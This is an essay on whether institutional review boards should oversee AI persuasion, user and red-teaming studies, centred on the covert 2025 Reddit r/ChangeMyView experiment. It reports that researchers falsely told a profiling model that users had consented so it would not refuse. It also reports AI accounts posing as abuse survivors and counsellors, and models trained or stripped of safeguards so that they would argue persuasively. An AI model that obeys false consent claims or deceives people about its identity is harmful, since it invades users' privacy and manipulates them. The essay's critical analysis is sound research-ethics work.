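# Should Institutional Review Boards Oversee AI Safety Experiments and User Studies?

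## What does an IRB review, and which AI studies fall under it?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that checks research on people before it begins. The term is American, but most other countries have similar committees, usually called research ethics committees, whose powers vary by country and field. IRBs developed around medical and psychological research, and their rules are still designed for studies in which a doctor works with a patient or a psychologist with a volunteer.

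Research on artificial intelligence now involves people. Researchers test whether a chatbot can change someone's political opinions, study how users interact with AI assistants, and pay people to find a model's faults by provoking it into misbehaving, which is known as red teaming. Many of these studies never go to an IRB, sometimes because the researchers did not know they should ask and sometimes because no law requires it. People disagree about whether IRBs should review more of them. Part of the disagreement is over what the law already covers, which even universities interpret differently.

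### Why boards exist and what they can do

The American system of research review grew out of scandals. From 1932, the US Public Health Service studied poor Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, misled them about their care, and left the disease untreated long after penicillin could cure it. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for mentally disabled children, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. After the Tuskegee study became public in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. In 1979, the commission created by the act published the Belmont Report, which bases research ethics on three principles. McKee (2023) restates them for AI researchers in *Human Participants in AI Research*. Respect for persons means honouring people's choices and protecting those whose capacity to choose is limited. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing benefits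 against risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.

The Common Rule, part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, turns these principles into procedure. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) gives its current wording. An IRB must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. It can also send an observer to watch how researchers obtain consent, and it can halt a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study after the board approves it, but they cannot approve one without the board's approval.

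To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept risks to participants as low as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also looks at the choice of participants, consent and privacy. (Possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge fall outside its remit.)

### Is it research, and is there a human subject?

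A study comes under these powers only if it meets several legal tests, and many AI projects fail the first, which is whether they count as research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether a project qualifies therefore depends on its purpose when it is designed. A firm that tries two chatbot personalities on its customers to pick one for its product is arguably not doing research in this sense, but it would be if it designed the same trial to learn how people in general respond to flattering chatbots.

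The research must also involve a human subject, defined as "a living individual about whom an investigator" does either of two things. The first is to obtain information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then use, study or analyse it. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information that identifies the person, even without contact.

Both routes matter for AI. Intervention includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes, so a study can count as intervention even if participants talk only to a chatbot and never to an investigator. The private information route covers chat logs, since what someone types to an assistant expecting confidentiality is probably private information. But if a company gives a university team such logs without names, and the team cannot readily work out who wrote them, the team's study has no human subjects,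 however intimate the conversations. The study does have human subjects if users' names or addresses remain in the text.

An experiment in which models talk only to other models, or sit a benchmark, has no human subject at all, whatever its dangers.

### Exempt studies

Research on human subjects may still be exempt from full board review. Three of the rule's eight exemptions matter most for AI studies. One covers surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, provided the records do not identify people, disclosure could not harm them, or a board has checked the privacy safeguards in a limited review. A questionnaire about how students use chatbots would normally fit. Another covers reuse of existing information, for instance when it is publicly available.

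The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" is the closest to experiments on AI. The participant must be an adult who agrees in advance, and the study must meet one of the same three privacy conditions. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on research protections, reasoned in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that board review probably adds little when the risk is low and people have agreed beforehand.

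A short conversation with a chatbot about tax policy, with questions about the participant's views before and after, could well qualify. A week of conversations designed to weaken someone's trust in vaccines would be much less likely to qualify, because the effect might last and do harm.

Deception narrows the exemption further. If participants believe they are arguing with another person when their partner is a language model, the study is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to take part in research in which they would be unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes. Researchers need not reveal the deception in the consent form, but they must include a warning that participants may be deceived. An experiment on people who do not know they are in a study cannot use this exemption.

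Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that an IRB must certify that a study is exempt, and that a researcher bound by the rule who skips this step violates it even if the study would have qualified. They cite section 46.109(a). In the current eCFR text, that section gives boards authority over exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption, so their reading looks too strong as a matter of federal law. Their advice is still sound in practice, because federal guidance has long discouraged institutions from letting investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt, and university policies commonly give that decision to the IRB or its office.

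### When a board may waive consent

A study that is not exempt needs review, and normally the informed consent of everyone in it. A board can waive consent, but only if it finds that the study meets all five conditions in section 46.116(f)(3):

1. The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use that information in a form that hides people's identities.
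4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give subjects further relevant information afterwards (debriefing).

Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is hard to apply to AI persuasion, and the regulation does not settle how to do it. A board could reason that people meet manipulative strangers online every day, so one more does not raise the risk. It could also reason that a machine that tailors its arguments to each reader is not an ordinary part of daily life, or at least was not until recently.

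A waiver of informed consent must also meet separate conditions on practicability and on participants' rights and welfare. A field experiment on an online forum may be impossible to run if everyone knows about it, which helps meet the practicability condition but not the one on rights and welfare. Under the Common Rule, a study like the covert 2025 Reddit experiment linked to the University of Zurich would have needed such a waiver.

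### Data from a worker and data about a worker

The hardest cases involve crowdworkers, whom researchers pay to do small tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Machine learning depends on them to label images, write questions and rate answers. Because researchers interact with crowdworkers and use what they produce, all of them seem to meet the definition of human subjects on a quick reading.

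Kaushik and colleagues think this reading overlooks the word "about". A worker who marks the verbs in a sentence supplies information about the sentence, not about herself. They also argue that the same task should fall in the same category whoever performs it. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. If supplying information to a project were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant in medicine would be one, which they call absurd.

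They have no doubt, however, that the crowdworkers in one study they describe were human subjects. Perez and colleagues asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, collected the workers' ages and genders, and analysed how deception varied with both.

Boards disagree about which studies count as human subjects research. Whittier College's IRB has advised that interviews about things, products or policies, such as campus cafeteria menus, may not count. Under Loyola University's test, a study counted, whatever its topic, if researchers interacted with participants and intended to publish. The same project could therefore need review at one university but not at another.

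Kaushik and colleagues have the better case on the wording of the regulation. McKee focuses on protection, and argues that recent incidents in crowdsourced data work are a strong reason to count the workers as participants, which would give them oversight they now lack. Kaushik and colleagues reply that labour and workplace law should protect people who are doing a job. But in the United States, platforms generally engage crowdworkers as independent contractors, who have far fewer legal protections than employees.

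### One red-teamer, three uses of her work

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory pays a freelancer to write prompts meant to draw insults or dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. The laboratory stores each prompt with the chatbot's reply.

Suppose the laboratory uses the prompts only to train a filter. The data come from her, but they are about the chatbot's weak points, so on the narrower reading she is helping with the research and is not a human subject. In a real project of this type, Xu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to coax unsafe replies out of a chatbot and used the results to train safer models. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that these workers may not have been human subjects, though a board with a test like Loyola's would probably have counted them.

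If a laboratory asks a red-teamer for her age, first language and work history, and compares which attackers break the model most often, it is studying people, and she is a human subject. Her task goes beyond a survey, so the laboratory would look to the exemption for benign interventions. That exemption requires the laboratory to have no reason to expect that the task will offend her. This would be hard to claim when her job is to provoke abuse from the model, so some form of board review is likely.

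If the laboratory measures her distress, the information is clearly about her. The exemption is even less likely to apply, because a researcher who sets out to measure distress has reason to doubt that the task is harmless.

She may read the same abuse and feel the same distress in all three projects. But when the laboratory only wants a filter, nobody measures how she feels, so the Common Rule may not cover her.

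The laboratory could also avoid review while still getting its answers. It collects the attacks along with the attacker's background and mood ratings, analyses only the attacks, and replaces her name with a code. It then releases the whole dataset, and a second team uses it to study which attackers succeed and which ones suffer. The laboratory obtained information about her but did not use, study or analyse it, and the second team never dealt with her and holds nothing that identifies her. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the two projects might not need review, although a single project that both collected and analysed the information about her would.

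They found the conditions for this loophole in published work. Several groups had crowdworkers write large question-answering and reasoning datasets, and released them with anonymised worker codes. Geva and colleagues later used the codes to show that models trained on text by one set of workers did poorly on text by others, and trained models to predict which worker had written each passage. This can happen without anyone intending to avoid IRB review, because machine learning researchers often come up with their questions after the data has been collected.

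Removing names protects workers from some misuse of the results, but it doesn't change how researchers treat them during data collection. Kaushik and colleagues would therefore add the word "releases" to the definition, so that collecting information about people and publishing it would count as much as analysing it. Because one team could still keep the data private and submit two separate protocols, Kaushik and colleagues also suggest that boards review connected studies as a whole. That would require researchers to foresee their questions, which the paper acknowledges they often cannot do. Changing the definition is simpler and would cover the more common case, in which the data is published.

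### How often AI papers mention review

The available counts are some years old and predate the current wave of user studies. A survey by Shmueli and colleagues, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the main language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 described IRB review or exemption. McKee looked at papers that collected original data from human participants, which made up about 9% of all papers at two large AI conferences. At NeurIPS (2021–2022), 53.6% of these papers mentioned independent ethical review and 43.8% mentioned consent. At AAAI (2021–2023), the figures were 9.9% and 2.6%.

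These figures cover only what papers reported, and a team may have obtained approval without mentioning it. McKee also had a language model do the annotation, in what he calls an exploratory assessment. The 14 out of 703 is also not a violation rate, because much of that crowdwork was plain labelling, which needs no review on the narrower reading. These caveats less easily explain the gap between the two conferences. In 2021 NeurIPS began using a checklist to ask authors about IRB review, which may explain part of the gap. Readers of AAAI papers from those years usually could not tell whether anyone independent had looked at how the authors treated their participants.

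### Research outside the rule

These requirements apply only under the Common Rule, which covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, as well as institutions that have agreed to follow it. A private company's user study is covered if a federal grant funds it, but usually not if the company pays for the same study itself. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical investigations of the products it regulates, which can include medical software but do not include ordinary chatbots.

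Federal rules bind universities less tightly than many of their researchers assume. Institutions that receive federal research money file a written assurance that they will follow the rules, and some used to extend it to all their research. Under the revised rule, the assurance covers only research that the federal government conducts or supports, according to a summary of the changes by Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. Many universities still require review whatever the funding source, but for a privately funded AI study, that requirement comes from university policy.

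State law can go further than the federal rule, which leaves such laws in force. Maryland requires anyone conducting human-subjects research there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the work. An AI company running a persuasion trial in Maryland would have duties that it could avoid in most other states. The gap in federal coverage is large for AI because companies do so much of the research. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, observes that commercial aims can conflict with participants' interests and that companies have far more money and legal skill than the people they study.

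### Changes since 2025

Federal oversight has meanwhile shrunk. SACHRP, whose advice helped boards interpret the exemptions, ended in March 2025. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees compliance with the rule, has lost staff, so it has fewer people to answer the questions Kaushik and colleagues put to it, especially what it means for information to be "about" someone.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also plans to propose loosening the Common Rule itself. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is "considering revising" the rule, for example by clarifying terminology, widening exemptions for some low-risk research and allowing more flexibility over trivial changes to a study plan. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), a list kept by an association of public universities, gives the title of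 the formal agenda entry (RIN 0937-AA16) as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight" and places it at the proposed rule stage. PRIM&R's *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a tracker from a professional body for research ethics, lists the entry under 1 July 2026 as an "Upcoming Proposed Rule", meaning that HHS had only announced that it intended to propose a rule.

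Critics have concentrated on medicine and on people who are easy to pressure. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, quotes the department's case for "a more risk-based application" of the protections and objects to its plan to revisit the meaning of undue influence. *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Research on Humans* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026), a more measured Hebrew-language news report from early October, points out that the entry doesn't include the full text of the new exemptions, so nobody can yet tell which studies would leave the present system or who would decide. It also reports that the department concedes that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive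 Arachnid, 2026), an activist blog post against the changes, still described them as plans at the end of October.

Until a final rule takes effect, the definitions, exemptions and waiver conditions above remain the law. That may take a while because agencies often miss the dates in the regulatory agenda, sometimes by years, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In AI research, a wider exemption for low-risk work would probably matter most to consented user studies and short persuasion trials, many of which are already close to the boundary of the benign-intervention category. It would not affect a company that pays for its own experiments and was never under the federal rule.

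## What did ethics review do in the 2025 Reddit persuasion experiment?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. A research ethics committee at the University of Zurich had seen the plan in advance and advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, which ban undisclosed AI. The researchers did not follow this advice, and they told the forum about the experiment only after they had finished.

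### How the experiment worked

People post an opinion on r/ChangeMyView and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The researchers, who have not made their names public, described their design in an abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments, and the models used those guesses to write a reply. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on past comments that had won deltas.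 Each time, the system drafted 16 replies, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented, and the researchers presumably added the claim because they foresaw that the model might otherwise refuse to profile strangers.

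### Results

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum and analysed the remaining 478. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. Profiling people made no detectable difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for personalised and generic replies (13–25% and 12–23%) overlap almost entirely.

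The analysis leaves out more than half the posts because they were deleted, and the abstract doesn't explain who deleted them or why. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, leaving those posts out would inflate the success rates. Assuming three groups of similar size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be between 6% and 7%, more than twice the human rate. The deletions could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

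The human baseline is also easy to beat. It averages over every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, whereas the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The researchers did credit a human comment with a delta won anywhere in the discussion beneath it, and they also compared the AI with individual users who commented often. Personalised replies still did better than about 99% of those users. But The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes no one else on the forum was using AI. A delta also shows only what a poster was willing to concede that day, and no one checked later whether the change of mind had lasted.

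A bigger problem is that the AI accounts invented life stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those stories from that of better arguments.

### What the researchers let through

According to the abstract, a member of the team reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them and found that the accounts claimed a personal identity in 657, or 43%.

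A language model did the coding, and the authors checked 100 of its identity labels by hand without finding systematic errors. Their category includes claims about jobs and nationality as well as trauma, so 43% is not the share of comments that could have hurt someone. Still, a language model has no job or childhood, so these claims were false, and some were serious. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

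If the assurance is true, someone on the team read the invented account of statutory rape and allowed it. The researchers later said in their defence that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", which suggests that they were checking what each comment argued for and did not count lying to a reader about having been abused as a harm.

The archive holds more comments than the 1,061 posts counted in the abstract. Moderators gave a still higher count of about 1,700, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783. No source reconciles these figures. Follow-up replies explain little of the difference, because the archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, nearly one per comment. The researchers counted posts while the experiment was, in their words, "still ongoing", so some comments probably came later. The archive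 also covers five Reddit forums, and it may lack comments that had already disappeared.

The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Reddit's systems had therefore caught most of the accounts early, which fits poorly with the abstract, where the researchers stress that users never suspected AI and urge platforms to build better detection. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne commentary, asks why Reddit then waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts.

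### What the committee advised, and what happened next

A researcher then employed at Zurich took the plan to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and the only one to use bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

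The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It told the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university says these were recommendations with no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

Advice of this kind is normal in Swiss social science. Under Switzerland's Human Research Act, a cantonal committee must approve research on disease and on the human body, but the Act does not cover a study of political argument on a forum. Unlike an American IRB, a Swiss university's own committee may have no power to refuse such a study.

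The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that no Zurich staff or students worked on it while it ran. The researchers nevertheless presented it to the moderators as a University of Zurich study.

The researchers also changed the design during the experiment. The moderators say the committee had reviewed a plan to use "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without consulting the committee again. The researchers had cited a provision that lets applicants submit a group of studies before settling the details of each one, so the committee may have reviewed little more than an outline. In the United States, the Common Rule requires researchers to get a board's approval before changing a study it has approved, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard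 to participants.

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators complained to the university, which replied that it had investigated carefully and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It is unclear how this fits with the university's statement that none of its people were involved. The principal investigator may have been someone other than the departed lead researcher, but the university has refused to identify anyone.

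In the same reply, the university said it could not block publication and did not think anyone should, because the project had produced "important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal". The moderators had raised their concerns before this reply, and they published their account on 26 April. Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish and later apologised. One of them told a Zurich colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The committee promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

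The university announced a further inquiry, including a review of how it assesses such studies. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the result, and the outcome of Reddit's demands is not public either. Dominika Blonski, the canton's data protection commissioner, told Swissinfo in 2025 that the profiling might have broken data protection law. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whether the university or private individuals had run the study. None of the case titles in her office's annual report, datenschutz.ch's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, is about Reddit.

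### Was it approved?

The researchers wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025) says the moderators were also told that the project met institutional standards. The university later described the committee as only advisory, which is hard to reconcile with the word "approved".

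Both sides may be describing the same document, an opinion with a reference number and three pieces of advice. The researchers could claim to have followed the advice to inform participants "as much as possible" by telling them afterwards, since they thought the experiment would fail if people knew about it. They could not say the same of the advice to comply fully with the platform's rules, because they admitted to the moderators that they had broken the ban on AI comments. The experiment they ran was therefore not one the committee had approved.

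### Could a board have waived consent?

The Swiss research magazine Horizons interviewed Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She describes a set of checks much like the Common Rule's waiver conditions.

Both require the risk to be minimal. The university judged that it was, but Hurst thinks an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably made the risk more than minimal. The university's view is easier to defend for the many comments on trivial subjects than for a conversation in which someone might describe real abuse to an invented survivor.

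The researchers have a stronger case when they argue that they could not have done the study with consent. They said that earlier trials used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and that people who know they are in a study can't show how an unsuspecting person responds to a malicious bot. Later work partly supports them, since it found that open and hidden persuasion can give very different results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

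But Kalla tested hidden persuasion on participants in an organised study, which weakens the claim that researchers must use strangers on a forum. Kalla's experiment could not have replaced the one on Reddit, because r/ChangeMyView is a different setting, where people come to hear opposing arguments. Researchers did not need covert research to test the broader question of whether AI can out-argue people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

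The waiver condition on identifiable private information may not have applied, because the profiles came from public posts. The condition on people's rights and welfare would have been much harder to meet, since users had joined a forum that bans undisclosed AI and the researchers broke that rule to profile and lie to them.

The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves, which was part of the debriefing needed. Hurst would also have let each person withdraw their data, but the notice that the moderators quote does not offer this.

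A board should have refused the waiver if it knew about the invented trauma, but might have granted it if it had seen only a plan for values-based arguments. Hurst concedes that she might not have foreseen the false identities either.

### Permission from the community

Hurst also says that researchers who work inside a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, a requirement that is not among the waiver conditions. The rule began with rural communities. She compares the moderators to school administrators, whom a researcher would ask before studying the pupils.

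The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they would have refused the experiment if asked, which would have settled the matter. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in. The moderator objected that this team had not asked and had manipulated members when it could have observed them.

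The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They chose a forum where people ask for opposing arguments. They also noted that their remaining accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 for the whole forum.

The complaint about trust does not depend on those numbers. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still believe they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Even a few bots can do this damage, because readers don't know which comments the bots wrote. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk, and said the forum's reaction was itself evidence of harm. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of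 the canton of Vaud, objected that the researchers had deliberately broken rules on which members had built their trust. He also told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics", and he thought the science in this study was poor.

Moderators are volunteers who cannot consent on behalf of millions of users, so their permission could only add to individual consent or a valid waiver. Giving moderators a firm veto would also let those who run a forum that spreads hatred or fraud block research into it. That objection matters little here because r/ChangeMyView was cooperative and the researchers were not investigating wrongdoing by it. Logan MacGregor, one of its moderators, told The Washington Post that he felt violated, but he also thought the researchers were well-meaning and right to worry about AI.

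### Who could have stopped it

The ethics committee identified the main problems a year before the public did. The researchers had its advice but chose to break the forum's rules, and they approved each comment that contained false testimony. The failures of judgement were mostly theirs, though the university added one when it described the risk of trauma as minimal after the moderators had complained.

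The committee also had no authority to refuse the study, enforce its advice or prevent publication. Only a public outcry led the researchers not to publish the paper. An American IRB with authority over the project could have withheld approval until the moderators agreed.

Even a binding decision might not have applied to a lead researcher who had left the university. Similarly, under American rules, a researcher who moves to an employer outside the Common Rule may no longer be under a board's oversight. In Zurich, uncertainty over jurisdiction also delayed the data protection commissioner, who could not tell whom to investigate. Reddit's rules and the forum's applied to the researchers wherever they worked. The committee's promise to consult communities first would mean considering those rules earlier in the review, but only for researchers who submit their real plans and stay at the university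 while carrying them out.

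## Does IRB review help or hinder studies of how AI affects people?

Other teams have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people who, unlike the Reddit users, agreed to take part. Most took their plans to ethics committees, which let them go ahead.

### Persuasion trials with consent

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be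 persuasive. But about 30% of the checkable claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

Tailoring arguments to the individual brought a small but measurable gain, about 0.4 points on average. The Reddit team detected no benefit, but it studied far fewer people and could easily have missed an effect that small. The trials with volunteers measured the effect more precisely.

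In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Their 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. AI's lead over specially coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

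Participants in that study had consented, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Researchers can therefore get consent and still conceal some details, as long as people know they are in an experiment.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes the riskiest of the three projects. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for it or against it. In most of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the first, which used a model with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. An ordinary version of GPT-4o had about the same effects. Telling it to use only accurate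 arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds, a finding developers can use.

The consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, those who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have lied, then had a second conversation in which another model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Anyone who closed the browser early would presumably have missed the correction.

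Researchers can use these trials to compare models, isolate what makes them persuasive, and test safeguards. The trials can't show how people behave when they don't know they're being watched, or how many would bother to argue with a chatbot if nobody paid them. Hackenburg and colleagues call the question of unpaid use unresolved in the 2025 paper. Ethical limits also narrowed what Costello and colleagues could measure. To avoid having participants spread conspiracy theories online, the researchers asked them to write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them.

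### Approved, exempt or outside review

A fourth study went ahead without ethics review. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to read neutral texts or AI-written arguments on ten political questions. The researchers had trained three of the four models on conspiracy websites so that they would not refuse to write persuasively. The arguments were personalised using details such as the reader's age, ethnicity and politics.

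| Study | What participants met | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | AI arguing about UK politics | Approval from an Oxford committee, MIT's committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | A human or AI persuader, without being told which | Approval from the Oxford committee and the institute's board |
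| Costello and colleagues | AI arguing for or against a conspiracy theory, usually free to invent evidence | Exemption from MIT's committee |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Personalised political arguments | None |

Dalmiere and colleagues say they needed no review because the study involved "only questionnaire-based data collection without any intervention on human participants". But randomly assigning people to read texts meant to change their minds is an intervention, both in ordinary language and under the Common Rule. The study looks fairly mild, since the questions included whether to keep the penny, and the researchers obtained consent and debriefed everyone. It may not have needed approval anyway, because the team works in France, where compulsory review mainly covers biomedical research. But the researchers appear to have decided for themselves that they didn't need review, and an independent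 reviewer would probably have noticed that they had misdescribed the study.

The exemption for the conspiracy study is more surprising, because that study set out to make people believe false things, while three bodies approved conversations about ordinary politics. Part of the difference may be wording. MIT's reference numbers for both projects begin with "E", so its committee may have put them in the same category, which one team called "approved" and the other "exempt".

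An exemption was defensible given the consent, the warning and the correction. But the American exemption for harmless interventions requires that lasting harm be unlikely, and the committee had to judge this before the experiments showed the correction worked.

The teams also handled their transcripts differently. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share them, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a persuasive model. Costello and colleagues published all the conversations from their first experiment online. There may be good reasons for both choices, but a participant could not have predicted either from the type of review. The type of review also doesn't indicate how carefully researchers treated people, since the exempt study had the most elaborate debriefing described in any of these papers.

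### Red teaming and dangerous tasks

The main worry in persuasion trials is what participants will come to believe. Red-teamers face a different risk because they may spend hours provoking a model into producing abuse or descriptions of violence and suicide. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that this can harm their mental health in ways that reading such material does not. To find a model's faults, a red-teamer may have to play the abuser and think up the next cruel request. Pendse and colleagues compare the work with that of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggest borrowing those professions' safeguards.

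The comparison between red-teamers and content moderators is an analogy, so we can't use it to estimate how many red-teamers become ill, but it has some support. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions.

Before such work starts, a board could insist that the consent form say what kind of material people will see, since "testing a chatbot" would not prepare anyone for sexual violence. It could also insist that people be able to skip a topic or stop altogether. McKee recommends paying those who withdraw for the time already spent. Otherwise a freelancer who needs the money isn't really free to leave. He also warns that confidentiality agreements, which AI companies sometimes ask participants to sign, may frighten people out of reporting a genuine risk.

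Fair pay is hard to set because low pay exploits people and very high pay may tempt them to ignore the dangers. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) draw on medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Ethical guidance for those trials ties payment to time, effort and inconvenience. It also calls for screening volunteers and providing follow-up care, including to those who withdraw. A red-teaming project could adopt all of these practices, for example by offering counselling and not assigning child abuse material to someone who has experienced abuse.

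A board can require these protections only if it has authority over the project. It often has no authority over red teaming, because the workers may not count as human subjects or a company may be paying for the work with its own money. An employer could provide the same protections without a board.

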